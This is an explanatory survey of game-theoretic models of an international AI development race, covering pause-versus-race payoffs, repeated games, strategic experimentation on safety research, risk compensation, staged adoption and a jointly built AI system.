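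Governments presumably also care whether their own people survive. Suppose each state that races causes harm h to both states. A state that races alone now gets 1 − h, and if both race, each gets −2h. Racing is still dominant if h is below 1, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, but restraint is dominant if h is above 1. The claim that racing always dominates is therefore true only if the power a state gains by racing always outweighs, for that state, the harm its own racing does to it.

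### If losing control matters too

Roussel and colleagues build on the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which teams give up safety for speed and only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. In the new model, two states each choose between pausing and racing. A state that pauses takes every precaution, while one that races gains 0.15 units of capability from its speed but has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins.

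Four quantities determine what the states do. The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to its rival. The cost of losing control is C, so a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck affects the result. The main change from the 2013 model is that C can be large. In that model, a disaster was worth 0, the same as losing to a fully hostile rival, so a team could never fear a disaster more than total defeat.

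Take two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 on average. A state that races against a pausing rival has a lead of 0.15, and its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.15/0.1)) ≈ 0.82.

It then succeeds with probability 0.85 and causes a catastrophe with probability 0.15, so racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) ≈ 0.695 − 0.123C.

Pausing is at least as good when 0.5 ≥ 0.695 − 0.123C, which means C must be about 1.6 or more. Since a safe loss is worth 0 here, the gap in value between a safe loss and a catastrophe must be at least about 1.6 times the gap between winning and a safe loss.

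If the rival races, a state that also races gets 0.425 − 0.15C, while a state that pauses wins only 18 percent of the time and gets about 0.182 − 0.123C. Pausing is then better only when C is above about 8.9.

The two thresholds are far apart because racing adds much less danger when the rival is already racing. Racing raises a state's chance of winning by 32 percentage points whether its rival races or pauses. It raises the risk of catastrophe from 0 to about 12 percent if the rival pauses, but only from 12 to 15 percent if the rival races. Between the thresholds, the game is an assurance game, in which each state pauses if it trusts its rival to pause. Below 1.6 it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 8.9 each state pauses whatever its rival does.

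When one state leads, the thresholds change and a fourth outcome becomes possible, in which the leader pauses while the laggard races. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these results for equal states and for a leader that is 0.2 ahead.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Trust decides | Leader pauses, laggard races |
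| 5 | Trust decides | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When C is 3 and the leader pauses, the laggard races, accepting the added danger to raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The leader still does better by pausing. It wins 62 percent of the time, and because only the winner can cause a catastrophe, the risk of one is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both states race.

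A lead can therefore help or harm a moratorium. When C is 3, equal states could both pause if they trusted each other, but if one state is ahead, the laggard would race even if it knew the leader was pausing. When C is 5, equal states still need trust, but a leader would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard would then prefer to pause too.

A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing more attractive. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. More luck has a similar effect. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a racing state can be less sure that its extra speed will win.

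In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, σ measures how decisive a small lead is, as in the model of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it. The result supports the view that luck encourages restraint, but it does not show how a state would behave if it doubted that superintelligence was possible.

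### How much depends on the assumptions

The 15 percent figure comes from surveys of experts. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, but they want to include other disasters, such as a permanent loss of human control. They cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes this bad. If the share was 38 percent, most of the researchers put the chance below 10 percent, so 15 percent is probably higher than the typical answer. The surveys also concern the overall danger of advanced AI, whereas the model depends on how much danger racing adds compared with pausing.

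The assumption matters a great deal. If racing brings the same speed as before but only a 5 percent risk, the cost at which a joint pause becomes stable rises from 1.6 to 6.8 for equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If the speed gained by racing shrinks along with the risk, as the paper's formulas assume, the threshold rises only to about 2.9. A government that accepts the whole argument but believes its engineers can race fairly safely may still find it better to race.

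In the model, a pause also carries no risk of catastrophe. If a paused programme that won still had a 5 percent chance of causing one, and racing kept its speed and its 15 percent risk, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7. A paused state can also still win, so a joint pause in the model ends with someone building a safe superintelligence. Such a pause is closer to slow and careful development than to the ban in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which might last indefinitely.

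States in the model must either pause completely or race. Roussel and colleagues defend this as closer to how governments decide, and suggest adding a third option in which a state continues development with more attention to safety. They expect that option to be rational only in very specific circumstances, but their own formulas suggest it would often be tempting. Suppose C is 2 and the other state is pausing. Pausing is worth 0.50 and racing 0.45, but a state that cuts its precautions slightly, accepting a 5 percent risk for a small gain in speed, gets 0.53. With equal states, some small cut raises a state's payoff whenever C is below 4. When C is between 1.6 and 4, a moratorium is therefore stable against open racing but not against minor cheating, which is likely to be harder for inspectors to detect.

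### Whether governments see the danger

Policy depends on how large C seems to the people in charge. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising, and begin with the warnings of 2023. In March, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems drew more than 30,000 signatures. In May, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

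Governments responded quickly. In October 2023, President Biden ordered AI developers to share the results of safety tests with the federal government. The next month, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks. Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes, and by May 2024 ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of them.

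This is good evidence that concern spread in 2023, but weak evidence that it has kept rising, because the paper does not compare answers to the same question over time. Its most recent figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's own polling, in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates this, but that poll dates from May 2023, and respondents were asked whether AI threatened humanity, to which 61 percent said yes. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the institute, which is another reason to want independent polls.

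The official measures are also compatible with racing, because none of them stopped anyone from building a more powerful system. Governments may also have come to value winning more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2024 a US congressional advisory commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and that the US AI Action Plan of 2025 called it imperative to win the race. A larger perceived advantage from winning raises the thresholds, so it could offset an increase in the perceived harm from losing control. A stable moratorium also depends on how the Chinese government sees both the advantage and the harm, and Roussel and colleagues offer little evidence of its views.

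### Returns on the way to AGI

States gain from AI research even before it produces superintelligence, since weaker systems bring profits and military uses. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) include these earlier gains in a model for RAND, an American research organisation, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still gets there first with probability x, which is less than a half. If one or both accelerate, both suffer a loss c when AGI arrives.

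Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the gain is

(0.5 − x)(A − B).

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, accelerating gains 0.25 × 8 = 2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than 2 and an assurance game if c is more than 2.

In this model, a country will not hold back while its rival accelerates, however great the harm. Once one country accelerates, both face the full harm, so the second adds no danger by joining in. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a careful state reduces the danger because it might win. Whether a state should ever pause alone therefore depends on whether a careful winner can prevent the harm a reckless loser would do. If dangerous experiments can cause a catastrophe before anyone wins, as Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest, pausing alone achieves less.

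Abraham and colleagues then divide the race into rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries collect their interim returns. If each country must choose one pace for the whole race, the baseline pace is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × (gain from accelerating − c) < baseline return − accelerated return.

The baseline return is what each country gets per round when both keep to the baseline pace, and the accelerated return is what a country gets per round by accelerating alone. Suppose the gain from the prize is 2, as above, and the loss from the danger is 1. If p is 0.9, so that AGI is probably some way off, the baseline return must exceed the accelerated return by at least 0.11 for restraint to hold. If p is 0.5, the difference must be at least 1. When the gain is larger than the loss, believing that AGI is near makes restraint harder to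 sustain.

When the danger outweighs the prize, that belief can have the opposite effect. Suppose that c is 3 and that accelerating brings 0.2 more per round than the baseline pace, perhaps because customers prefer the newest systems. The baseline pace is then stable only if p is below about 0.83. Countries are careful if they expect AGI soon, because they fear the catastrophe, but accelerate for the money if they think it is far away. A high p therefore undermines cooperation here, although Abraham and colleagues list it among the conditions that help.

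Retaliation makes cooperation easier. Suppose again that the gain is 2 and the cost is 1. Suppose also that in each round, each country gets 1 if both keep to the baseline pace and 0.8 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 1.2. If each had to choose one pace for good, restraint would fail at every value of p. If each instead plays the grim trigger, accelerating in every round after the other first does, restraint is stable when p is above 0.5, because a country that cheats gets the extra 0.2 for only one round and then gets 0.8 instead of 1 in each later round.

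This calculation assumes that each country discovers a breach by the next round. Abraham and colleagues therefore conclude that the United States and China would need ways to share information and verify each other's conduct, as well as a common view of the danger. They recognise that a second mover might benefit from the leader's work, which would change the payoffs. They also recognise that the United States may care more about building the most advanced systems and China more about putting them into wide use. If so, neither would see the other's lead as a total loss.

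Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic about repetition. It models the United States and China in a series of increasingly complicated games. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.

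Both RAND papers find that shared danger can make restraint worthwhile, but they disagree about whether repeated interaction helps. In Abraham and colleagues' model, repeated rounds give each country something to lose by cheating. That effect is weaker if a breakthrough or a first strike can remove the rival's ability to retaliate.

### What winning is worth

Those who see a prisoner's dilemma and those who see an assurance game disagree partly about how much a state would gain by winning. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions common in arguments for a race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that if both are true, a race increases the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that the game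 is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

A state that believes its rival is about to gain the power to dominate it may see attacking first as the safer choice. But a decisive advantage also makes losing worse, which means a higher W in the model of Roussel and colleagues. Raising W from 0.7 to 1 doubles the cost at which equal states can sustain a joint pause. A government that considered foreign domination as bad as a catastrophe would have W = 1 and C = 0, and it would race. Katzke and Futerman are right only if governments think a catastrophe is much worse than defeat. That is plausible if the catastrophe is human extinction, but less so if the country could recover from it.

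Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether more advanced AI would give a state a decisive advantage. A state with very advanced AI could perhaps dominate one with today's systems, but its rivals would probably be only slightly behind. Each step ahead gives little advantage, so dominance might require a lead of many steps. Turning better AI into military strength also takes factories and large numbers of weapons, and robotics has advanced slowly. A long lead would be hard to protect, because keeping out the most capable states requires the highest of five levels in a common security ranking, and AI companies generally reach only the second or third.

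They also doubt that a safe victory would remove the danger. Even if the winner's AI did exactly what its owners wanted, a small group could use it to seize power, a frightened rival could start a war, or people could gradually hand control to machines to stay competitive. Racing leaves less time to prepare for these dangers. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

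One argument for racing is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such a rapid process would also be the hardest to control, so the leader might end up with no advantage. That risk lowers the value of winning, but it would not stop a government from racing if it was confident that its own engineers could keep control.

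Another reply is that if the rival is going to race anyway, most of the danger exists whatever one does. The earlier example partly supports this objection. Against a rival that was certain to race, a state of equal strength added only 3 percentage points of risk by racing, and it raised its chance of winning from 18 to 50 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do in that situation. They consider it unrealistic, because no rival is certain to race and one state's racing makes the other more likely to follow. They add that there was no true AGI race in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and skilled staff still moved between countries. They also cite research that found no good evidence that China was racing to build AGI. However, a state's behavior when it sees no race is weak evidence of what it would do if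 its rival paused and gave it a chance to get ahead.

Even states that have kept to a pause for years may abandon it near the end. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that good verification prevents reckless behaviour while AGI is still far away, but also lets a lagging state see when its rival is about to succeed. The laggard, facing what it sees as total defeat, may then deploy an unsafe system of its own. This is the best reply to both papers, because it holds even if everyone understands the danger. Since the laggard panics only if the winner takes everything, *Strategic Preemption* recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the benefits of AGI.

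Sharing the value of a win could make the laggard more willing to pause. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, with a leader 0.2 ahead and W = 1, the laggard races against a pausing leader unless C is above about 3.6. If the states agree to give the loser half the value of a safe win, W falls to 0.5 and the threshold to about 1.3. The promise has to be credible, though, and a winner with a decisive advantage would have little reason to keep it. It is most credible when winning gives less than total dominance, but the laggard also needs sharing least in that case.

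Some analysts think a race could improve stability. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a paper by the political scientist Sarah Kreps on how faster AGI development could make relations between states more stable. Given the payoffs in the models above, speed could do this only if it made racing less dangerous or winning less valuable.

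### How people and AI models play

These models calculate what players should do given their payoffs, while simulations show what players actually do. Between 2020 and 2024, groups played 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a simulation of possible AI futures. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants play senior US national security officials on a committee that recommends a response to an AI crisis. Because the participants all represent one government, these exercises can show how it might reason about a rival, but not how two governments would reach or break an agreement.

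Games with human players can reveal options and misunderstandings that a table of payoffs leaves out, but they cannot show how likely a moratorium is, because the designer must assume how dangerous AI is and how much a lead helps, both of which are disputed. The players also lose nothing when a simulated race ends badly, and they do not answer to voters, generals or a ruling party.

Researchers can run far more trials with AI models. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben and colleagues used a language model to turn catalogued AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the payoffs of a standard game. In one, a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits. Across all the scenarios, 15 AI models failed to choose the action that was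 best for the players together 39 percent of the time. The table shows how often some of these models chose that action.

| AI model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

The stag hunt column is the most relevant to a moratorium. Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, try to show that the AI race is a stag hunt. In that game, the AI models chose restraint only 57 percent of the time on average, not much more often than in the prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-5.2 chose it less often than in the prisoner's dilemma. Showing that two states are in a stag hunt would not guarantee that they cooperate. But Cobben and colleagues also found that changes to the games improved the results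 by up to 31 percent, and that mediation helped most.

The benchmark counts restraint in a prisoner's dilemma as success because restraint maximises the players' total payoff. The scores therefore don't measure good strategy, since a player that nearly always shows restraint, as Claude 4.5 Opus did, gives its rival every opportunity to exploit it. Two human readers agreed on the type of game in 26 of 30 sampled scenarios, so the texts mostly convey the intended payoffs. The scenarios are clearer than politics, where officials have to work out for themselves how dangerous a race is and what their rival wants.

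The differences between AI models are another reason for caution. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint ranged from 2 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus, so the results depend heavily on which company trained the model. We cannot infer from these scores, or from the choices of people in a simulation, whether the American and Chinese governments think C is above the threshold, or whether either believes the other does.

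## Exploring and exploiting when rivals can learn from each other

A moratorium is useful only if somebody uses the time to learn how to build advanced AI safely. That work takes money and skilled people, but the results often help everyone, including rivals that paid nothing. Each state or company therefore has a reason to wait for the others to do it. Economists study this problem with games of strategic experimentation, in which several players choose between a familiar option and an uncertain one, and each can see how the others' trials turn out.

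*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) sets out the standard version of this problem. The bandits are slot machines, one with a known payout and one with an unknown one. Keller and colleagues have in mind health authorities trying a new drug, or oil companies drilling at an unexplored site.

### Why the group gives up too early

Suppose two AI developers each use a safety method worth 1 a year. A new method is either good for both or useless to both. If it is good, a developer using it has a success worth 20 at random times, about once every ten years, so the method is worth 2 a year on average. A useless method never succeeds, so a single success proves that the new method is good. Both developers grow more pessimistic the longer they go without a success. Both discount the future at 10 percent a year.

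Let p be the chance that the new method is good. A developer working alone gives up 1 a year to use the new method and expects 2p in return, so exploring costs it 1 − 2p a year. It also has a 0.1p chance per year of a first success, after which it would earn 2 a year instead of 1. An extra 1 a year forever is worth 10 today at this discount rate, so the chance of a discovery is worth 0.1p × 10 = p a year. The developer should give up when the cost equals this gain:

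1 − 2p = p, that is, when p = 1/3.

Two developers who act as one count the benefit to both. A discovery by either is now worth 20, so they give up when 1 − 2p = 2p, or p = 1/4.

The same reasoning gives the general formula. Let s be the yearly value of the safe option, g that of a good risky one, N the number of cooperating players, and μ the discount rate divided by the rate of successes. At the point of giving up,

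s − gp = N × p(g − s)/μ,

and solving for p gives the cutoff that Keller and colleagues prove to be optimal:

p = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs).

With the numbers above, this is 1/(N + 2), so ten cooperating developers would continue until the chance of success fell to 1 in 12.

The lower cutoff matters because a good method can go years without a success by chance. If both developers start at p = 1/2, one working alone gives up after about 7 years without a success, and a good method has a 50 percent chance of producing none in that time. The cooperating pair gives up after about 11 years of combined work without a success, and misses a good method one time in three.

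When the developers act separately, each weighs everything it gives up by exploring against only its own share of the benefit. A lone developer makes the same calculation, so exploring stops at 1/3 however many developers there are. They also slow down long before that, because each would rather watch the other explore than explore itself. The table applies the formulas of Keller and colleagues to the case where both developers behave the same way.

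| Chance that the method is good | Effort of one developer alone | Effort of each of two acting separately | Effort of each of two cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 100% | 14% | 100% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 40 percent, the two developers together put in about a quarter of the effort that one would alone, so adding a second developer slows learning. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) describes a similar pattern in a related model, where adding players lowers total exploration at beliefs where players split their effort between the two options.

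Keller and colleagues show that players learn faster when they share the burden of exploring more evenly by taking turns. But if the number of turns is finite, whoever has the last one has no reason to continue below 1/3. The same backward reasoning undermines cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. With infinitely many turns, each shorter than the one before, the players can get close to 1/4, although more slowly than a cooperating pair would. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, point out that this solution does not arise as the limit of games in which players act at fixed intervals, however short. Developers plan by the quarter or the year, so they probably cannot use it.

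### When results are ambiguous, secret or valuable

In this example, one success settles whether the method works, so a discoverer gains nothing from its rival's later trials. With weaker evidence, a developer might explore for longer in the hope that an encouraging result would bring others back to the method. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, trace this encouragement effect to Bolton and Harris (1999). The effect probably applies to much AI safety research, where a technique that works on one model may fail on the next. But Bolton and Harris found that free-riding still outweighs encouragement, so the effect only reduces the problem.

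Secrecy can have the opposite effect. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), players can see what their rivals try but not the results. A player may keep exploring to make a rival believe the exploration has succeeded, so that the rival also explores and reveals information through its choices. In that setting, players never explore too little and may explore too much. AI companies can be in a similar position when a rival's spending is easier to observe than its results.

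Free-riding also depends on who benefits from a discovery. If the discoverer kept the whole gain, earning an extra 2 a year while its rival got nothing, its private cutoff would be 1/4, the same as for the cooperating pair. If it could also take 1 a year from its rival, it would keep exploring until a cutoff of 1/5, which is too long for the pair. So the theory predicts too little exploring of safety methods that help everyone, but not necessarily of new capabilities that a company can keep to itself.

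### When an accident hurts everyone

Exploring can also cause harm. In *Breakdowns*, players try a risky machine that may be good or bad, and they learn from its failures. For example, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787.

Suppose a safe system costs 1 a year to run. A risky system costs nothing if it is good, but if it is bad, it causes an accident costing 20 about once every ten years. The discount rate is again 10 percent. The first accident proves that the system is bad, and each year without one makes the players more confident that it is good. The formulas in *Breakdowns* imply that one player alone would run the risky system if the chance of its being bad was at most 67 percent. Two cooperating players would accept up to 75 percent. Two players acting separately would run it, at least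 part of the time, up to about 72 percent.

In the model in *Breakdowns*, having a partner makes each player more willing to explore, because a period without accidents encourages the other to join in and share the work of learning. The players still explore less than would be best for them jointly. The paper therefore does not prove that rivals explore dangerous technologies too much. Its model assumes that each accident hurts only the player who has it, while everyone learns from it.

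Some accidents would be less confined. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear bomb might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but according to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the physicists remained worried until they tested the first bomb in 1945. If the danger had been real, countries with no part in the project would have suffered as much as the United States.

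To see what happens when harm spreads in this way, suppose we change the example so that an accident causes a loss of 20 to each of two states, whichever one is responsible. Each state either runs the risky system until the first accident anywhere, after which both use the safe one, or uses the safe system throughout. The chance that the risky system is bad is 60 percent. The table gives each state's expected loss as a constant yearly amount, with A's loss first.

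| Expected yearly cost | B uses the safe system | B runs the risky system |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the safe system | 1, 1 | 1.6, 0.9 |
| A runs the risky system | 0.9, 1.6 | 1.2, 1.2 |

A loss of 20 from an accident is equivalent to losing 2 a year forever, and using the safe system afterward loses another 1 a year, for a total of 3. If A alone runs a bad system, the expected delay before the accident halves this loss to 1.5. Since the chance that the system is bad is 60 percent, A's average loss is 0.9. If both run it, the accident comes sooner, so each loses 2 if the system is bad, or 1.2 on average.

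This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it remains one as long as the chance that the system is bad is between 50 and 67 percent. Below 50 percent, both states gain if both run the system. Above 67 percent, the dilemma becomes an assurance game, because neither state wants to run the system alone.

Both errors arise because others share the results of a player's exploration. A player explores too little when others share the benefit of what it learns, and too much when they share enough of the harm. Running a new AI system in public may both give others useful information and expose them to harm, so we cannot tell which error is larger without knowing how informative the trial is and how far an accident would spread.

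### Using a technology before its dangers are known

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) prove a result about adopting a new technology too quickly. In their model, the new technology's productivity grows faster than the old one's, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back. They suggest schools as an example, because it may be impossible to remove language models from teaching even if the models turn out to harm learning.

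Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least damage. Under fairly weak conditions, it is best to speed up only when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. An industry should adopt the technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster.

Suppose that in some industry the new technology yields 1.2 a year, growing by 3 percent annually, and the old one yields 1, growing by 1 percent. The discount rate is 5 percent. If there is going to be a disaster, it has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year. It would do damage equal to twice the new technology's output, and there would be a 50 percent chance that the industry could not switch back. Under the paper's rule, the industry should adopt the new technology only if the probability that there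 will be a disaster is below about 4.7 percent. A firm that used the same rule but counted only half of the damage would adopt it at any probability below 16 percent.

In this model, faster progress, which advocates of rapid AI adoption often cite, can be a reason for more delay. If the new technology grew by 4 percent a year instead of 3, the threshold would fall from 4.7 to 2.8 percent, because the damage from a disaster would also grow faster. Faster progress supports delay only if the damage grows with the technology's power and is large enough to outweigh its benefits.

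Acemoglu and Lensman prove that firms adopt a technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. In their model, people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, so the result doesn't show that firms experiment too much. If people could discover certain harms only through use, some early use would be valuable, especially if it were easy to reverse. Which assumption is better depends on the harm. Before a model's release, researchers can study whether it gives dangerous instructions, but they may learn how it affects schools only after many pupils have used it.

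Safety Not Guaranteed, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, also assumes that waiting brings knowledge, but adds a rival. Two states compete to use a new technology first, and each may learn more about it in any period. A state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Using a more powerful version makes a state more likely to win, but also raises the risk of a disaster that hurts both states.

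In this model, safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one example, one state is ahead, losing the race is 30 percent as bad as a disaster, and each state has a 25 percent chance of learning more in each period. If each attempt to use the most powerful version has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states can find it best to wait, and the overall risk is about 4 percent. If research lowers the risk per attempt to 15 percent, both use their most powerful versions at once, and the overall risk rises to about 16 percent. Even lowering the risk per attempt to 5 percent would leave the overall risk slightly higher than it was before the research.

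Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and find that larger safety improvements eventually reduce the danger. Small improvements are also more likely to help when the states are more hostile. Such states use the powerful version even when it is quite dangerous, so making it safer changes their behaviour less.

The model concerns states using a finished technology for strategic advantage, so applying it to AI companies is an inference. Companies may also learn from using their systems, which the model leaves out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment with people that gives some support to the idea that rivals take more risks when they are behind. But the risk built up separately for each player, so the experiment does not show how people behave when their risks endanger everyone.

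### Which research gets done

Developers also choose whether to invest in scaling, which means training larger models with more computing power, or in a different approach that might be more capable or easier to control. Market competition can lead too many of them to choose the same approach.

Suppose scaling has a 50 percent chance of leading to a discovery worth 10, and an alternative approach has a 20 percent chance of leading to another discovery worth 10. Two companies that pursue the same approach split its value equally. If each company pursues a different approach, the scaling company expects 5 and the other expects 2, for a total of 7. But the company working on the alternative would expect 2.5 from scaling, so it switches, and the total falls to 5. This example assumes that a second company adds nothing to an approach's chance of success. A real second team would add something,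 which would reduce the waste.

The alternative would need a 25 percent chance of success to keep one company working on it. If the rival could copy a discovery and take half its value, it would need a 50 percent chance. Safety research may have the same problem, because a company that makes AI safer may capture only a small part of the benefit. Crowding and free-riding then both lead to too much scaling and too little of everything else.

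This is a prediction, and there is little evidence that AI developers behave this way. Gan describes competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and estimates the size of the incentives behind racing, but the estimates come from a calibrated model, not from records of how companies assign their researchers. Small budgets for alternatives would not settle the question either, because outsiders could not tell why the budgets were small. A company that thinks an alternative has a 5 percent chance of working would neglect it for good reason, while one that thinks it has a 20 percent chance might neglect it because of the incentives above. Better evidence would come from comparing what companies' own researchers think each line of research is worth with what the companies spend on it.

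### Dividing, sharing and staging the work

In the example with two research lines, the companies could agree to divide the lines between them and split the proceeds. Each would expect 3.5 instead of 2.5, and neither would gain by moving back to scaling, since it would receive half of a smaller total. The agreement works best when outsiders can tell which line a company is pursuing and the companies can measure the proceeds. Neither condition is certain to hold in AI research, where two lines may use the same staff and computers.

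*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. Such a pact can enforce itself. When being first is very valuable, though, the two states can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. That seems plausible, because a leader that is barely ahead has little to offer and one that is far ahead has little reason to share. Of these models, the pact is the closest to a division of research between states, but the result is theoretical and no AI agreement has tested it yet.

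Sharing the cost of tests is simpler. If each of the two developers in the opening example pays half the cost of the other's exploring, a developer's own cost falls from 1 − 2p to (1 − 2p)/2. It then stops exploring when p falls to 1/4, where (1 − 2p)/2 = p. A cooperating pair would stop at the same point. A jointly funded laboratory could have the same effect if both developers would otherwise free-ride and neither can hide its findings.

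More information can leave players worse off. Keller and Rady show that when players in *Breakdowns* are unsure enough to divide their effort, they would turn down free but weak evidence about the risky machine. The evidence would help each player choose, but each would lose more from how it changed the others' behavior. Shared safety results could also have the perverse effect that Stafford and colleagues describe, if they made a dangerous system just safe enough for both states to use.

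When accidents hurt everyone, it matters most whether a test can contain them. Suppose the risky system has a 60 percent chance of being bad, and the two states can test it in a laboratory that reveals accidents at the same rate as ordinary use but does no harm. They keep using the safe system in the meantime. The best plan is to test for about 11 years. If there is no accident in that time, the chance that the system is bad falls to a third, and both states can run it. Each state's loss under this plan is equivalent to 0.93 a year, compared with 1 if they never use the risky system and 1.2 if they run it immediately.

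The advantage is small and depends on good containment. If an accident in the laboratory did a tenth as much harm to each state as one outside it, the expected loss under the best plan would be 0.99, hardly better than giving up the system. Some dangers may also appear only when millions of people rely on a system, and a longer test would not reveal them.

Staged release is meant to deal with this problem by expanding use gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a tax set separately for each industry could produce the best pace of adoption. If governments cannot do that, they can still help by banning the technology in the industries where it could do the most harm until a disaster seems sufficiently unlikely. The order of adoption matters because companies may start in the wrong industries. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media platforms, which could profit from AI-generated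 disinformation that damages democracy.

No regulator can impose such a schedule on states. Under the 11-year plan, a state that secretly skipped the test and ran the system immediately would expect a loss of about 0.8, compared with 0.93 if it kept to the plan. It would also benefit from its rival's test results while the rival kept testing. The states would also have to agree beforehand on what 11 years without incident would prove, which is difficult if they start with different beliefs about the danger.

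## One AI system built by two nations that disagree

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, treats a difference in beliefs between two states as a basis for trade between them. He considers two nations that could build one very powerful AI system together instead of racing to build two. Each has its own aims and beliefs, and each can withdraw if it dislikes what the system would do. He asks what policy the nations should give the system, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do after every possible series of observations.

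Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the United States and China to back a single leading laboratory. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized states, and estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. The members of any such project would have to decide whose wishes the system serves when they disagree.

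### Why fixed weights fail

The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic answer. Let U be nation A's utility, another word for its payoff, and let V be nation B's. Harsanyi's theorem says that if the two nations share the same beliefs, a Pareto optimal policy maximises the expected value of

wU + (1 − w)V,

where w is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. The nations would only have to bargain over w.

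Critch shows with a small example that this fails when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

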